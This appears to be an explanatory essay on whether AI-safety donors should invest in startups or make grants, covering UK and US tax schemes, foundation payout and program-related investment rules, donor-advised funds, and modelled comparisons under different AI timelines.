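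Britain also subsidises the purchase of shares in young companies. Under the Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS), an investor gets 30% of her money back as income tax relief, and the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme (SEIS), for the very youngest companies, gives back 50%. If she holds the shares for at least three years and keeps the income tax relief, she pays no capital gains tax on them. If they become worthless, she can set the rest of her loss against her income:

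| For each £100 invested by a 45% taxpayer | Relief at the start | Further relief if the shares become worthless | Her loss in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIS | £30 | £31.50 | £38.50 |
| SEIS | £50 | £22.50 | £27.50 |

This failed EIS investment costs her less than the £55 that a £100 grant would cost her after tax. An American in the same position loses between $76 and nearly all of the $100.

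A successful investor gets tax relief when she buys the shares and can still use Gift Aid when she gives away the proceeds. After relief, each pound of EIS shares costs her 70p, so a 3x return is equivalent to 4.3x on her own money. In the main example, this raises the value of the returned money from 0.72 to 1.03, so investing beats a grant even if the startup's work does no good. With SEIS, the value rises to 1.44.

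Limits on the schemes stop a rich donor from relying on them. She can claim relief on up to £1 million of EIS investments a year, or £2 million if the extra goes to research-heavy companies, but on only £200,000 under SEIS. The company needs a permanent base in the UK, and she can't own more than 30% of it. Her shares also can't give her first claim on the company's assets, as preferred shares usually do.

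She also cannot copy the American method of giving unlisted shares. British law exempts such a gift from capital gains tax but gives no income tax relief for it, so she will usually do better by waiting for the exit and giving cash. The 30% refund helps AI safety only if she invests it or gives it away. If she spends it on herself, charities receive three times as much as they would from a grant, instead of 4.3 times.

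## What rules apply to foundations and donor-advised funds?

Donors can't take back money they have put in a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, but that money can still buy startup shares. US law is strictest with foundations. It treats a foundation's share purchase much like a grant if the main purpose is charitable, and otherwise as an ordinary investment. A purchase made mainly to reuse the returns is an ordinary investment.

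### The 5% payout

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2026), it must pay out at least 5% of the value of its investments each year. It has until the end of the following year to do so, and owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Grants count towards the payout, and so do program-related investments (PRIs), which a foundation makes mainly for a charitable purpose.

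Suppose our donor has a foundation with $20 million in index funds, so it has to pay out about $1 million a year. If it buys $1 million of shares in a safety startup and they qualify as a PRI, it has met that year's requirement without making any grants. Under the IRS's *§ 53.4942(a)–2* (2012), the foundation also excludes the shares when it calculates the 5% in later years. That lowers its required payout by about $50,000 a year compared with keeping the $1 million in an index fund.

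### Which safety startups qualify for a PRI?

The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*, a guide to the rules on risky investments by foundations, sets out three tests:

- The main purpose of the investment must be charitable, scientific, educational or similar.
- Making money can't be a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or elections can't be a purpose at all.

For the second test, it matters whether people who only wanted a profit would probably have invested on the same terms.

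A foundation can't turn a share purchase into a PRI by promising to give away the profits. In one of the official examples, a foundation buys $100,000 of a company's shares and spends the dividends on its charitable work. The purchase is not a PRI because only the dividends support that work, and the company's own work is unrelated to the foundation's purpose.

But a PRI may turn out to be very profitable. One of the nine examples the Treasury added in the Federal Register (2016), the US government's official journal, involves a recycling business in a developing country. The business can't raise enough money because its expected return is too low for the risk, although it could pay very well if it succeeds. A foundation that wants to reduce pollution buys shares on the same terms as the few commercial investors, and the purchase qualifies as a PRI.

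None of the examples involves AI. In the closest one, a drug company could develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people, but expects too little profit to try. A foundation buys shares in a subsidiary that will develop it. The subsidiary must publish its results and sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford, but it may charge everyone else the market price.

An AI safety company could copy this arrangement. Suppose a small company has a promising test for whether an AI model is hiding what it can do. Venture capitalists turn it down because only a handful of AI developers would buy the test. A foundation buys $1 million of shares, expecting a below-market return. In exchange, the company agrees to publish its research and let universities and government testers use the test for free, while charging developers full price. This investment would probably pass,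 since the foundation is paying for scientific research in the public interest.

Suppose a startup sells monitoring software to banks, and venture capitalists want more of its $3 million seed round than is available. A foundation buys $1 million of the shares on the same terms, hoping to triple its money and grant the proceeds. This would probably not qualify as a program-related investment (PRI), because profit is clearly a significant purpose and other investors would have taken the foundation's place. An investment in Anthropic's Series A would also have been hard to defend as a PRI if Tallinn is right that Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere.

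The tests therefore favour companies with a high direct effect and a low expected return. Investing in them suits a foundation that wants to fund neglected work, since its money is less likely to displace another investor's, but it is a poor way to build up money for later grants.

According to the Federal Register, a company's status as a benefit corporation, a legal form for businesses with a social purpose, doesn't settle whether an investment in it qualifies as a PRI. Agreeing from the start on a condition for selling the shares can help if the condition is tied to the charitable purpose. For example, the company might have to buy the shares back if it stops publishing its safety research. Such a condition would also protect the foundation if the company later switched to building more powerful AI, because a PRI can lose its status after a critical change in circumstances.

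A foundation doesn't need the IRS's approval before it invests. It can ask for a private ruling, but commenters on the 2016 rules wanted something quicker and cheaper, and the Treasury didn't provide it. A seed round could easily close before a ruling arrived, so a foundation will usually rely on its lawyers' opinion. It also has to check the company beforehand, sign a written agreement and collect regular reports on how the company uses the money.

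### What happens when a PRI pays off

If a foundation gets back money that once counted towards its payout, it must add that money to its required payout for the year it arrives. Suppose the $1 million of shares returns exactly $1 million in 2034. The foundation then has to pay out its usual 5% plus $1 million by the end of 2035. Either grants or another PRI would count. So the law requires the foundation to reuse the principal for charity, though not necessarily for AI safety.

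How gains are treated is less clear. If a foundation counts a $1 million share purchase towards its payout and later sells the shares for $3 million, it might have to add only the $1 million to its required payout, or the whole $3 million. The IRS regulation covers the gross amount received from a sale "to the extent that" the purchase counted towards the payout, which could mean either amount.

The larger figure has some support. The form's instructions refer to the "proceeds" of a sale and don't mention a limit at the original cost. *Reg. 53.4942(a)-3 Qualifying distributions defined*, the companion regulation, has an example in which a foundation sells a building it had used to exhibit paintings, and all the proceeds count, less the direct costs of selling. But the building wasn't a PRI, and the example dates from when Congress calculated the payout differently. A foundation should get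 legal advice before it puts a $2 million gain back into its endowment. If it may do so, it has to pay out only 5% of that gain a year, or $100,000 at first.

The requirement has less effect on foundations that pay out more than they must, because they can carry the excess forward for five years. If ours had $3 million of unused excess, it could set that against the proceeds of the sale and keep them all invested. With IRS approval, a foundation can also count money toward the requirement when it sets the money aside for a specific project, then pay it out over up to five years. That would help if a sudden exit gave it more money than it could grant well in two years.

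If the startup fails, the foundation recovers nothing, so it has nothing to add. It keeps the credit for the original $1 million, as it would for a grant that achieved nothing.

### Investing the endowment instead

A foundation can buy shares in the bank-software startup as a mission-related investment, which uses endowment money to seek a market return while also fitting the foundation's mission. The purchase does not count towards the 5% payout, and the shares remain part of the assets used to calculate it.

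That can become a problem if the shares rise sharply in value. At the listing price, $1 million of Anthropic's Series A shares would be worth $324 million and could raise the required payout by as much as $16.2 million a year, while a lock-up might prevent the foundation from selling any. A foundation with only $20 million of other assets would then have to spend most of them in a year. It could give away some of the shares instead, since gifts of property count toward the payout at market value, but only if Anthropic and the terms of the lock-up allowed it.

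Foundation managers also have to invest with ordinary care. If an investment puts the foundation's charitable work at risk, the foundation owes a tax of 10% of the investment. Managers who knew of the danger also owe 10%, and the foundation owes another 25% if it doesn't remove the danger in time, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations*. PRIs are exempt from these taxes, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *IRS Provides Guidance on Mission Related Investments by Private Foundations* notes that mission-related investments are not.

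Foundations can still invest in startups under this standard. The IRS's *Investments Made for Charitable Purposes* (2015) lets managers accept a lower return from an investment because it serves the foundation's purposes. The IRS may look closely at high-risk investments, but it considers the whole portfolio and doesn't penalise managers for a loss they could not have foreseen. Putting $1 million of a $20 million endowment into several startups is therefore much easier to defend than putting $10 million into one.

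Taxes on the returns are low. Foundations pay 1.39% on their net investment income, according to Counsel Stack's *Excise tax based on investment income*. On a $2 million gain, that comes to $27,800, while an individual could owe $476,000 on shares that don't qualify for the small business exemption.

A mission-related investment is also easier to justify than a PRI, because it replaces other investments rather than grants. If the foundation would not have granted the money this year, the investment only has to do better than an index fund, whereas a PRI that replaces grants has to do as much good as those grants.

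Suppose the startup returns 2x after eight years, a world index fund returns 2.5x, and a dollar spent on safety then does 30% as much good as one granted today. If the foundation gives away all the proceeds, each dollar invested in the startup does 0.60 times as much good as a dollar granted today, and each dollar in the fund does 0.74 times as much. The startup's direct effect therefore has to exceed 0.14 to beat the fund and 0.40 to beat a grant now. The 5% payout requirement is a minimum, so a board that thinks grants are much more valuable now can pay out more, and it should then require the startup's direct effect to exceed 0.40.

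### When the donor owns shares too

The law bars most transactions between a foundation and its "disqualified persons", who include its large donors, its managers and their close families. The donor can't sell her startup shares to her foundation, even at a fair or generous price. If she and other disqualified persons hold more than 35% of the votes in the startup, it also becomes a disqualified person, so the foundation generally can't buy new shares from it or lend it money.

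The *Internal Revenue Code* also forbids using a foundation's assets for an insider's benefit. Suppose the donor personally owns $6.4 million of shares in a startup that is about to run out of cash, and her foundation rescues it with $1 million. Even if the foundation only wanted to support the research, its money also protected her shares. If the IRS treats this as self-dealing, she owes 10% of the amount involved, or $100,000, for each year until she corrects it, and another 200% if she doesn't correct it in time. Small, incidental benefits are allowed, but rescuing her own investment probably doesn't qualify.

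A separate rule usually limits a foundation and its insiders to a combined 20% of a company's voting shares. If the donor owns 6.7%, her foundation can own up to 13.3%. If she founded the company and owns 25%, her foundation can generally own no more than 2%. PRIs are exempt from this limit, according to UTCLE, which trains lawyers in Texas. But a PRI doesn't count towards the payout if the foundation or its insiders control the company, and the ban on self-dealing still applies.

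She can avoid most of this by investing either personally or through the foundation, but not both. If she already owns shares, she can give them all to the foundation, though she may lose a large deduction. When she gives a foundation unlisted shares that have risen in value, she can normally deduct only what she paid for them. If she paid $1 million for shares now worth $3 million, she can deduct $1 million, while a gift to a public charity would let her deduct $3 million. A gift to the foundation gets the full deduction only if the foundation passes on the entire value within two and a half months after the end of the year, which it could hardly do if it intends to keep the shares.

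### Donor-advised funds

A donor-advised fund is an account held by a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor deducts her gift immediately, and the sponsor invests it until she recommends grants. The account has no yearly payout requirement, and the sponsor normally pays no tax on gains from shares in an ordinary corporation.

If the sponsor of a donor-advised fund will buy startup shares, an American donor does better to invest through the fund than to own the shares herself. When she invests personally, the tax deduction increases only her grants. When she gives to the fund, she gets the deduction before the money is invested, so if she also gives the fund her tax savings, $1 million of her own money buys $1.54 million of shares. In the main example, this lowers the direct effect that the startup needs from 0.43 back to 0.28.

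The early deduction also helps if the startup fails, because she has still saved $346,500, while a loss on her own shares might have saved her only $1,110 a year. If the startup returns 30x, the income limits on deductions no longer matter, since she deducted the $1 million at the start. In the example with a 10% chance of a 30x return, the direct effect needed falls from 0.78 to 0.28. A cash gift to a foundation works similarly, but she can deduct only up to 30% of her income each year, compared with 60% for cash gifts to a sponsor.

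It can be difficult to find a sponsor that will do this. The sponsor owns the money and can refuse any recommendation. Most large sponsors offer donors a choice of ordinary funds. Many also accept gifts of private shares, but generally aim to sell them as soon as they can. A few, such as ImpactAssets, let donors recommend buying shares in a particular private company. These sponsors may require a large account, charge extra fees and take weeks to check the company, by which time a popular seed round may have closed. It is safer for the donor to get the sponsor's agreement before giving the money, because she can't take it back if the sponsor refuses.

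The limit on business holdings also applies to donor-advised funds. Formize's *Formulier 4720 Instructies*, a copy of the IRS's instructions for Form 4720, lists them among those that may owe the tax. Shares held by the donor and her family count towards the 20% limit, so she can't avoid it by moving part of a large stake into a fund. If she gives shares that take the fund over the limit, the sponsor normally has five years to sell the excess.

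As with the Anthropic staff's accounts, the returns must go to charity, but there is no deadline for giving them away and the donor doesn't have to choose AI safety. If she worries that she will put it off, she can ask the sponsor whether it will enforce a deadline for spending the money.

### Ordinary companies and foreign nonprofits

Some rich donors use a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary legal form for American businesses. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose one for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. An LLC can buy shares in any startup, keep them for decades and make grants from the proceeds, with no required payout and no limit on its holdings.

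If the donor is the sole owner of an LLC, the tax authorities normally treat its money as hers. She gets a deduction only when the LLC gives to a charity, not when she puts money in. She pays tax on gains as if she had bought the shares herself, and can use the same exemption for small business stock. She can also take the money out and spend it on herself, so an LLC doesn't ensure that she recycles the returns.

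The main advantage of investing outside a charity is that the returns can fund political work. A foundation can't earmark grants for lobbying without paying a penalty tax, and neither foundations nor donor-advised funds can support candidates. A donor who wants her returns to fund campaigns for rules that AI companies oppose should therefore keep at least some of her investments outside a charity.

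A nonprofit can also invest directly, as Macroscopic Ventures did from Switzerland when it bought Anthropic shares. The American payout rule doesn't apply to foreign foundations that get at least 85% of their support from outside the US. Local law determines what they may buy. In England and Wales, for example, charities have had a legal power since 2016 to make "social investments", which both further their purposes and earn a financial return. Unlike an American foundation making a PRI, these charities don't have to show that profit was an insignificant motive.

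Such a nonprofit is most useful to donors in its own country, since an American usually can't deduct a gift to it. An American could instead give to a US public charity that invests in startups. That charity isn't subject to the 5% payout requirement or the 1.39% tax, but it has to raise money from a reasonably broad group of donors to remain a public charity.

### The routes compared

The table assumes an American donor and a startup that is an ordinary corporation.

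| Route | When she can deduct | Tax on gains | Payout credit | Freedom to invest | Returns bound to charity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation, program-related investment | When she funds the foundation | At most 1.39% | Yes, but recovered principal adds to the payout | Low: profit can't be a significant purpose | Yes |
| Foundation, mission-related investment | When she funds the foundation | 1.39% | No | Medium: must be prudent and within the 20% limit | Yes |
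| Donor-advised fund | When she funds the account | Normally none | No payout required | Depends on the sponsor, within the 20% limit | Yes, with no deadline |
| Her own LLC | When the LLC gives to charity | As for an individual | No payout required | High | No |
| Nonprofit outside the US | Usually never | Depends on local law, often none | No US payout if it meets the 85% test | Depends on local law | Usually |

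## Which donors should invest and which should grant?

A donor with $1 million and no special access to startups should usually grant it, and a donor who expects transformative AI within three years should almost always grant. Investing looks better for a foundation that has more money than good grants to spend it on. It is about as good as granting for a donor who is fairly sure that a useful startup will fail without her investment.

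### The inputs

The test adds the good a startup does directly to the good its returned money can do, counting a good grant today as 1. The low case below is unfavorable to investing, and the high case is favorable.

- **Multiple: 1.3x, 2x or 3x.** Norwegian angels averaged about 2x, and eight years at American venture's ten-year return would give slightly more than 3x ("What do early-stage startups return to their investors?"). The low figure is close to the median 2019 fund's paper multiple of 1.33x in Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance*.
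- **Years to exit: 10, 8 or 5.** Startups typically take about eight years to list or five to find a buyer, and many are still private after ten ("How long is the money locked up?").
- **Yearly fall in the value of a safety dollar: 25%, 14% or 5%.** Lifland and colleagues' forecast, extended to later years, implies about 25%, and the expert panel's dates imply less than 5% ("How does the arrival date of transformative AI change the choice?"). The 14% is the figure in most of the earlier examples.
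- **Direct effect: 0, 0.1 or 0.3.** These are guesses. Open Philanthropy, discussing startups in animal welfare, gave a reason to guess low: if others would fund a company anyway, an impact investor probably just pushes up its valuation a bit.
- **Share of the proceeds given to AI safety: 80% for individuals and 100% for the foundation**, whose board can reserve the money for this purpose.

A donor who thinks a startup will otherwise go unfunded gets a higher direct effect from investing but a lower return multiple, because other investors have turned the company down. For a donor who expects transformative AI within three years, safety money loses 50% of its value a year if the chance that she is right is 88%, 40% if it is 78%, and 25% if it is 58%.

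The individuals' best alternative is a grant worth 1. The foundation has already made its best grants, so its next one is worth only 0.5. It can also hold a world index fund, which grows by 8.9% a year if it matches its average return over the last 25 years. Nobody pays tax on the gains.

| Donor | Case | Multiple | Years | Direct effect | Yearly fall in value | Investing does | Best alternative does | Multiple needed |
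|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, no special access | Low | 1.3x | 10 | 0 | 25% | 0.06 | 1 | 22x |
| | Middle | 2x | 8 | 0.1 | 14% | 0.58 | 1 | 3.75x |
| | High | 3x | 5 | 0.3 | 5% | 2.16 | 1 | 1.1x |
| Foundation with a surplus | Low | 1.3x | 10 | 0 | 25% | 0.07 | 0.50 | 8.9x |
| | Middle | 2x | 8 | 0.1 | 14% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.6x |
| | High | 3x | 5 | 0.3 | 5% | 2.62 | 1.19 | 1.1x |
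| Startup's only likely backer | Low | 0.5x | 10 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.12 | 1 | 20x |
| | Middle | 1.5x | 8 | 0.6 | 14% | 0.96 | 1 | 1.7x |
| | High | 3x | 5 | 1.8 | 5% | 3.66 | 1 | None |
| Expects AI within three years | Low | 1.3x | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 | 1 | 1,280x |
| | Middle | 2x | 8 | 0.1 | 40% | 0.13 | 1 | 67x |
| | High | 3x | 5 | 0.3 | 25% | 0.87 | 1 | 3.7x |

These results multiply averages together, so they are too high if startups tend to succeed in the worlds where safety money is least useful.

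### The donor with $1 million

In her middle case, a safety dollar loses 14% of its effectiveness a year for eight years, so it then does 0.86^8 = 0.30 times as much good as it does today. She doubles her money and gives away 80% of it, so the returned money is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.48. The direct effect adds 0.1, for a total of 0.58. Her $1 million therefore does as much good in the startup as $580,000 of grants would.

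To match a grant, the returned money would have to be worth 0.9, which requires a multiple of 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.30) = 3.75, or 18.0% a year. Walker and Dowd report that 15.5% a year was enough to put a venture fund in the top quarter of funds started in the same year, for every year from 2017 to 2024. She would therefore need to pick one of the better funds within that quarter, and she has no special access to any of them.

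She can do slightly better by investing through a charity such as the funding platform Manifund. Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI security startups, raised money there by selling a SAFE, a contract that later turns into shares. Any returns go into the investor's Manifund balance, which she can only give away. If she gives all of it to AI safety, her total rises from 0.58 to 0.70, still well below the total from a grant.

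### The foundation with a surplus

The foundation could be right to buy the same shares on the same terms, because its other options for that money are worse. *A foundation’s investments could do as much good as its grants, potentially* points out that a foundation granting 10% of its assets a year has the other 90% invested, usually with little thought for their effect on the world. The essay tentatively argues that the best investments do at least a tenth as much good per dollar as the best grants, which would be consistent with a direct effect of 0.1. But its evidence is rough modelling of forestry and drug development, and it found essentially no institutional funds for AI safety. It suggests a foundation could seed one, since the fund's manager would then have a commercial reason to bring in other investors.

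The foundation's margin is thin. If the index fund repeats its returns from the last ten years instead of the last 25, it is worth 0.74 and beats the startup. Recent venture funds have also done worse than the middle case assumes. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 US VC Valuations and Returns Report* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that funds formed from 2015 to 2018 left investors 2% to 17% ahead of the S&P 500, while those formed from 2019 to 2022 are 6% to 32% behind it so far.

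A foundation may also be wrong to think it has run out of good grants. MacAskill estimated that the good opportunities available now could absorb perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replied that this was far too low, pointing to the roughly $20 billion that people would spend on the 2026 American elections. If the value of the foundation's next grant would be 0.8 rather than 0.5, it should make the grant.

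### The startup's only likely backer

In the middle case, this donor has a 60% chance of being right that nobody else will fund the company. If she is right, a dollar invested in the startup does as much direct good as a dollar granted, and if she is wrong, it does none. Including the good done by reusing the returns, a dollar invested does 0.96 times as much good as a dollar granted. She would need a 64% chance of being right to break even.

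Seldon Labs, an accelerator, says the startups in its first batch raised more than $10 million. It claims responsibility for at least $565,000 of direct investment in them, or under 6%, and credits itself with making one company's round succeed. Even by its own account, most of the money would probably have arrived without it. A donor should want specific evidence that a startup can't raise the money elsewhere, such as a list of investors who declined and their reasons. If they declined because the market is too small, the direct effect may still be high. If they doubted the founders, she should lower both the direct effect and the multiple.

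The direct effect can also shrink after she invests, if the company drifts from its mission. *AI safety needs startups* argues that companies are better placed than nonprofits to get monitoring tools into sensitive industries, but one complaint in the discussion of it is that safety companies have a very bad record of sticking to their mission. Seldon Labs lists this kind of drift among the most likely ways its programme could fail. If drift halves the direct effect from 0.6 to 0.3, her total falls to 0.66.

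In the high case, she is 90% sure and the startup does twice as much good per dollar as a grant, perhaps because her money lets it raise more from others. She should then invest even if she expects to lose all the money she puts in.

### The donor who expects AI within three years

Investing is not the better choice for her in any case in the table. Even if she could sell at 2x after three years, the total would be only 0.45. An early sale might also bring much less than the paper value. According to Forge Global figures cited by Stanford and colleagues, a tenth of private share sales were priced about 47% or more below the last funding round.

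She could dispute the assumption that money is useless once AI arrives. MacAskill and Davidson argue on Forethought's podcast that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a hard deadline for spending. They consider 10x the low end of plausible returns on AI investments. If her investment returned that much and late money kept 10% of its value, she would do slightly better than with a grant. But no data on startups support an average return of 10x, and she could sell listed AI shares when she needed the money.

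A fast grant suits her beliefs much better. *When you donate can matter more than where* cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and argues that starting a safety project three months sooner is therefore very valuable.

### Which input matters most

Whether the donor with $1 million should invest or grant depends most on how quickly safety money loses value. Each row below changes only one input from her middle case.

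| Input | Range | Investing does | Value at which she breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the value of a safety dollar | 25% to 5% | 0.26 to 1.16 | 6.9% |
| Multiple | 1.3x to 3x | 0.41 to 0.82 | 3.75x |
| Years to exit | 10 to 5 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 3.8 years |
| Direct effect | 0 to 0.3 | 0.48 to 0.78 | 0.52 |

Only the yearly fall in value can raise her total above 1 within its range. The inputs rank differently for the other donors. The multiple matters most for the foundation, because the value of its index fund also depends on what safety money can do later. The direct effect matters most for the startup's only likely backer, whose total rises from 0.46 to 2.16 as that effect goes from 0.1 to 1.8. It also matters most for the donor who expects AI soon, since she can hardly count on the returned money.

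### How far reasonable people could differ

Researchers have measured return multiples and exit times, but mostly for startups unrelated to AI safety. A donor has to judge the investment's direct effect, how much a dollar for safety will be worth later, and how willing she will be to give in the future.

Opinions differ widely on how much money will be worth to AI safety later. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, because political opportunities are closing. The commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* who wanted a 40% return to wait a year used admittedly made-up numbers, but they implied that safety money loses 29% of its value annually. At that rate, the donor with $1 million gets a total of 0.21. If she instead accepts the expert panel's AGI dates and expects no other loss of value, she gets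 1.49. Two careful people could therefore differ by a factor of seven about the same startup because of this assumption alone.

They may also disagree about returns. In the discussion of *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, one participant assumed 5% a year after inflation, while another thought 50% to 100% was reasonable for specialised AI funds. Over eight years, the first rate would turn $1 into about $1.50, and the second would turn it into about $26 to $256. The higher estimate was based partly on the fund Situational Awareness, which later lost 65% in one quarter.

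### When to split the money

Splitting doesn't help a donor whose last dollar does as much good as her first. In her middle case, if she grants half of her $1 million and invests the other half, the total is 0.79, halfway between 0.58 and 1. Being unsure of the inputs doesn't change this, because she can average over their possible values and choose the option that does better on average. She might still make one small investment to learn how startups work, but she might not find out for years whether she is good at choosing them.

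Splitting the money between grants and shares is best when each further grant does less good than the one before. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and its first $20 million of grants does 1 unit of good per dollar. After that, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total granted, so it falls to 0.5 at $40 million. If shares do 0.70 units per dollar, as in the middle case, the foundation should grant about $29 million, at which point the next grant also does 0.70, and invest the other $71 million.

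| Plan | Good done, in millions of dollars of good grants |
|---|---|
| Grant all $100 million | 52 |
| Invest all $100 million | 70 |
| Grant $29 million, invest $71 million | 77 |

The foundation may not find $71 million of shares worth buying. If it finds only $20 million, it should grant about $34 million and keep $46 million in the index fund at 0.59.

### What happens if everyone does the same

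The test assumes that one donor's choice doesn't affect anyone else. If many foundations put their surplus into the few safety startups available, they will bid up the price. A 50% rise would cut the middle multiple from 2x to 1.33x and the foundation's total from 0.70 to 0.50, below the index fund. The direct effect would also fall, since each investor would mostly displace another. AI startups in general are already getting more expensive. Stanford and colleagues put the median valuation before a Series A at $78 million in early 2026, 31% higher than in 2025, and warn that rising entry prices reduce the multiple at exit.

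If every donor invested instead of granting, nonprofits would close and their researchers would take other jobs, so the next grant would be worth far more than 1. If every donor granted at once, organisations would struggle to use the money, and the next grant would be worth less than 1. Cook and Corlouer advised the field as a whole to spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year and leave the rest invested.

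Most of the field's potential funding is already invested, largely in Anthropic shares that their owners can't yet sell. A donor with $1 million in cash therefore moves the field closer to that range by granting the money.
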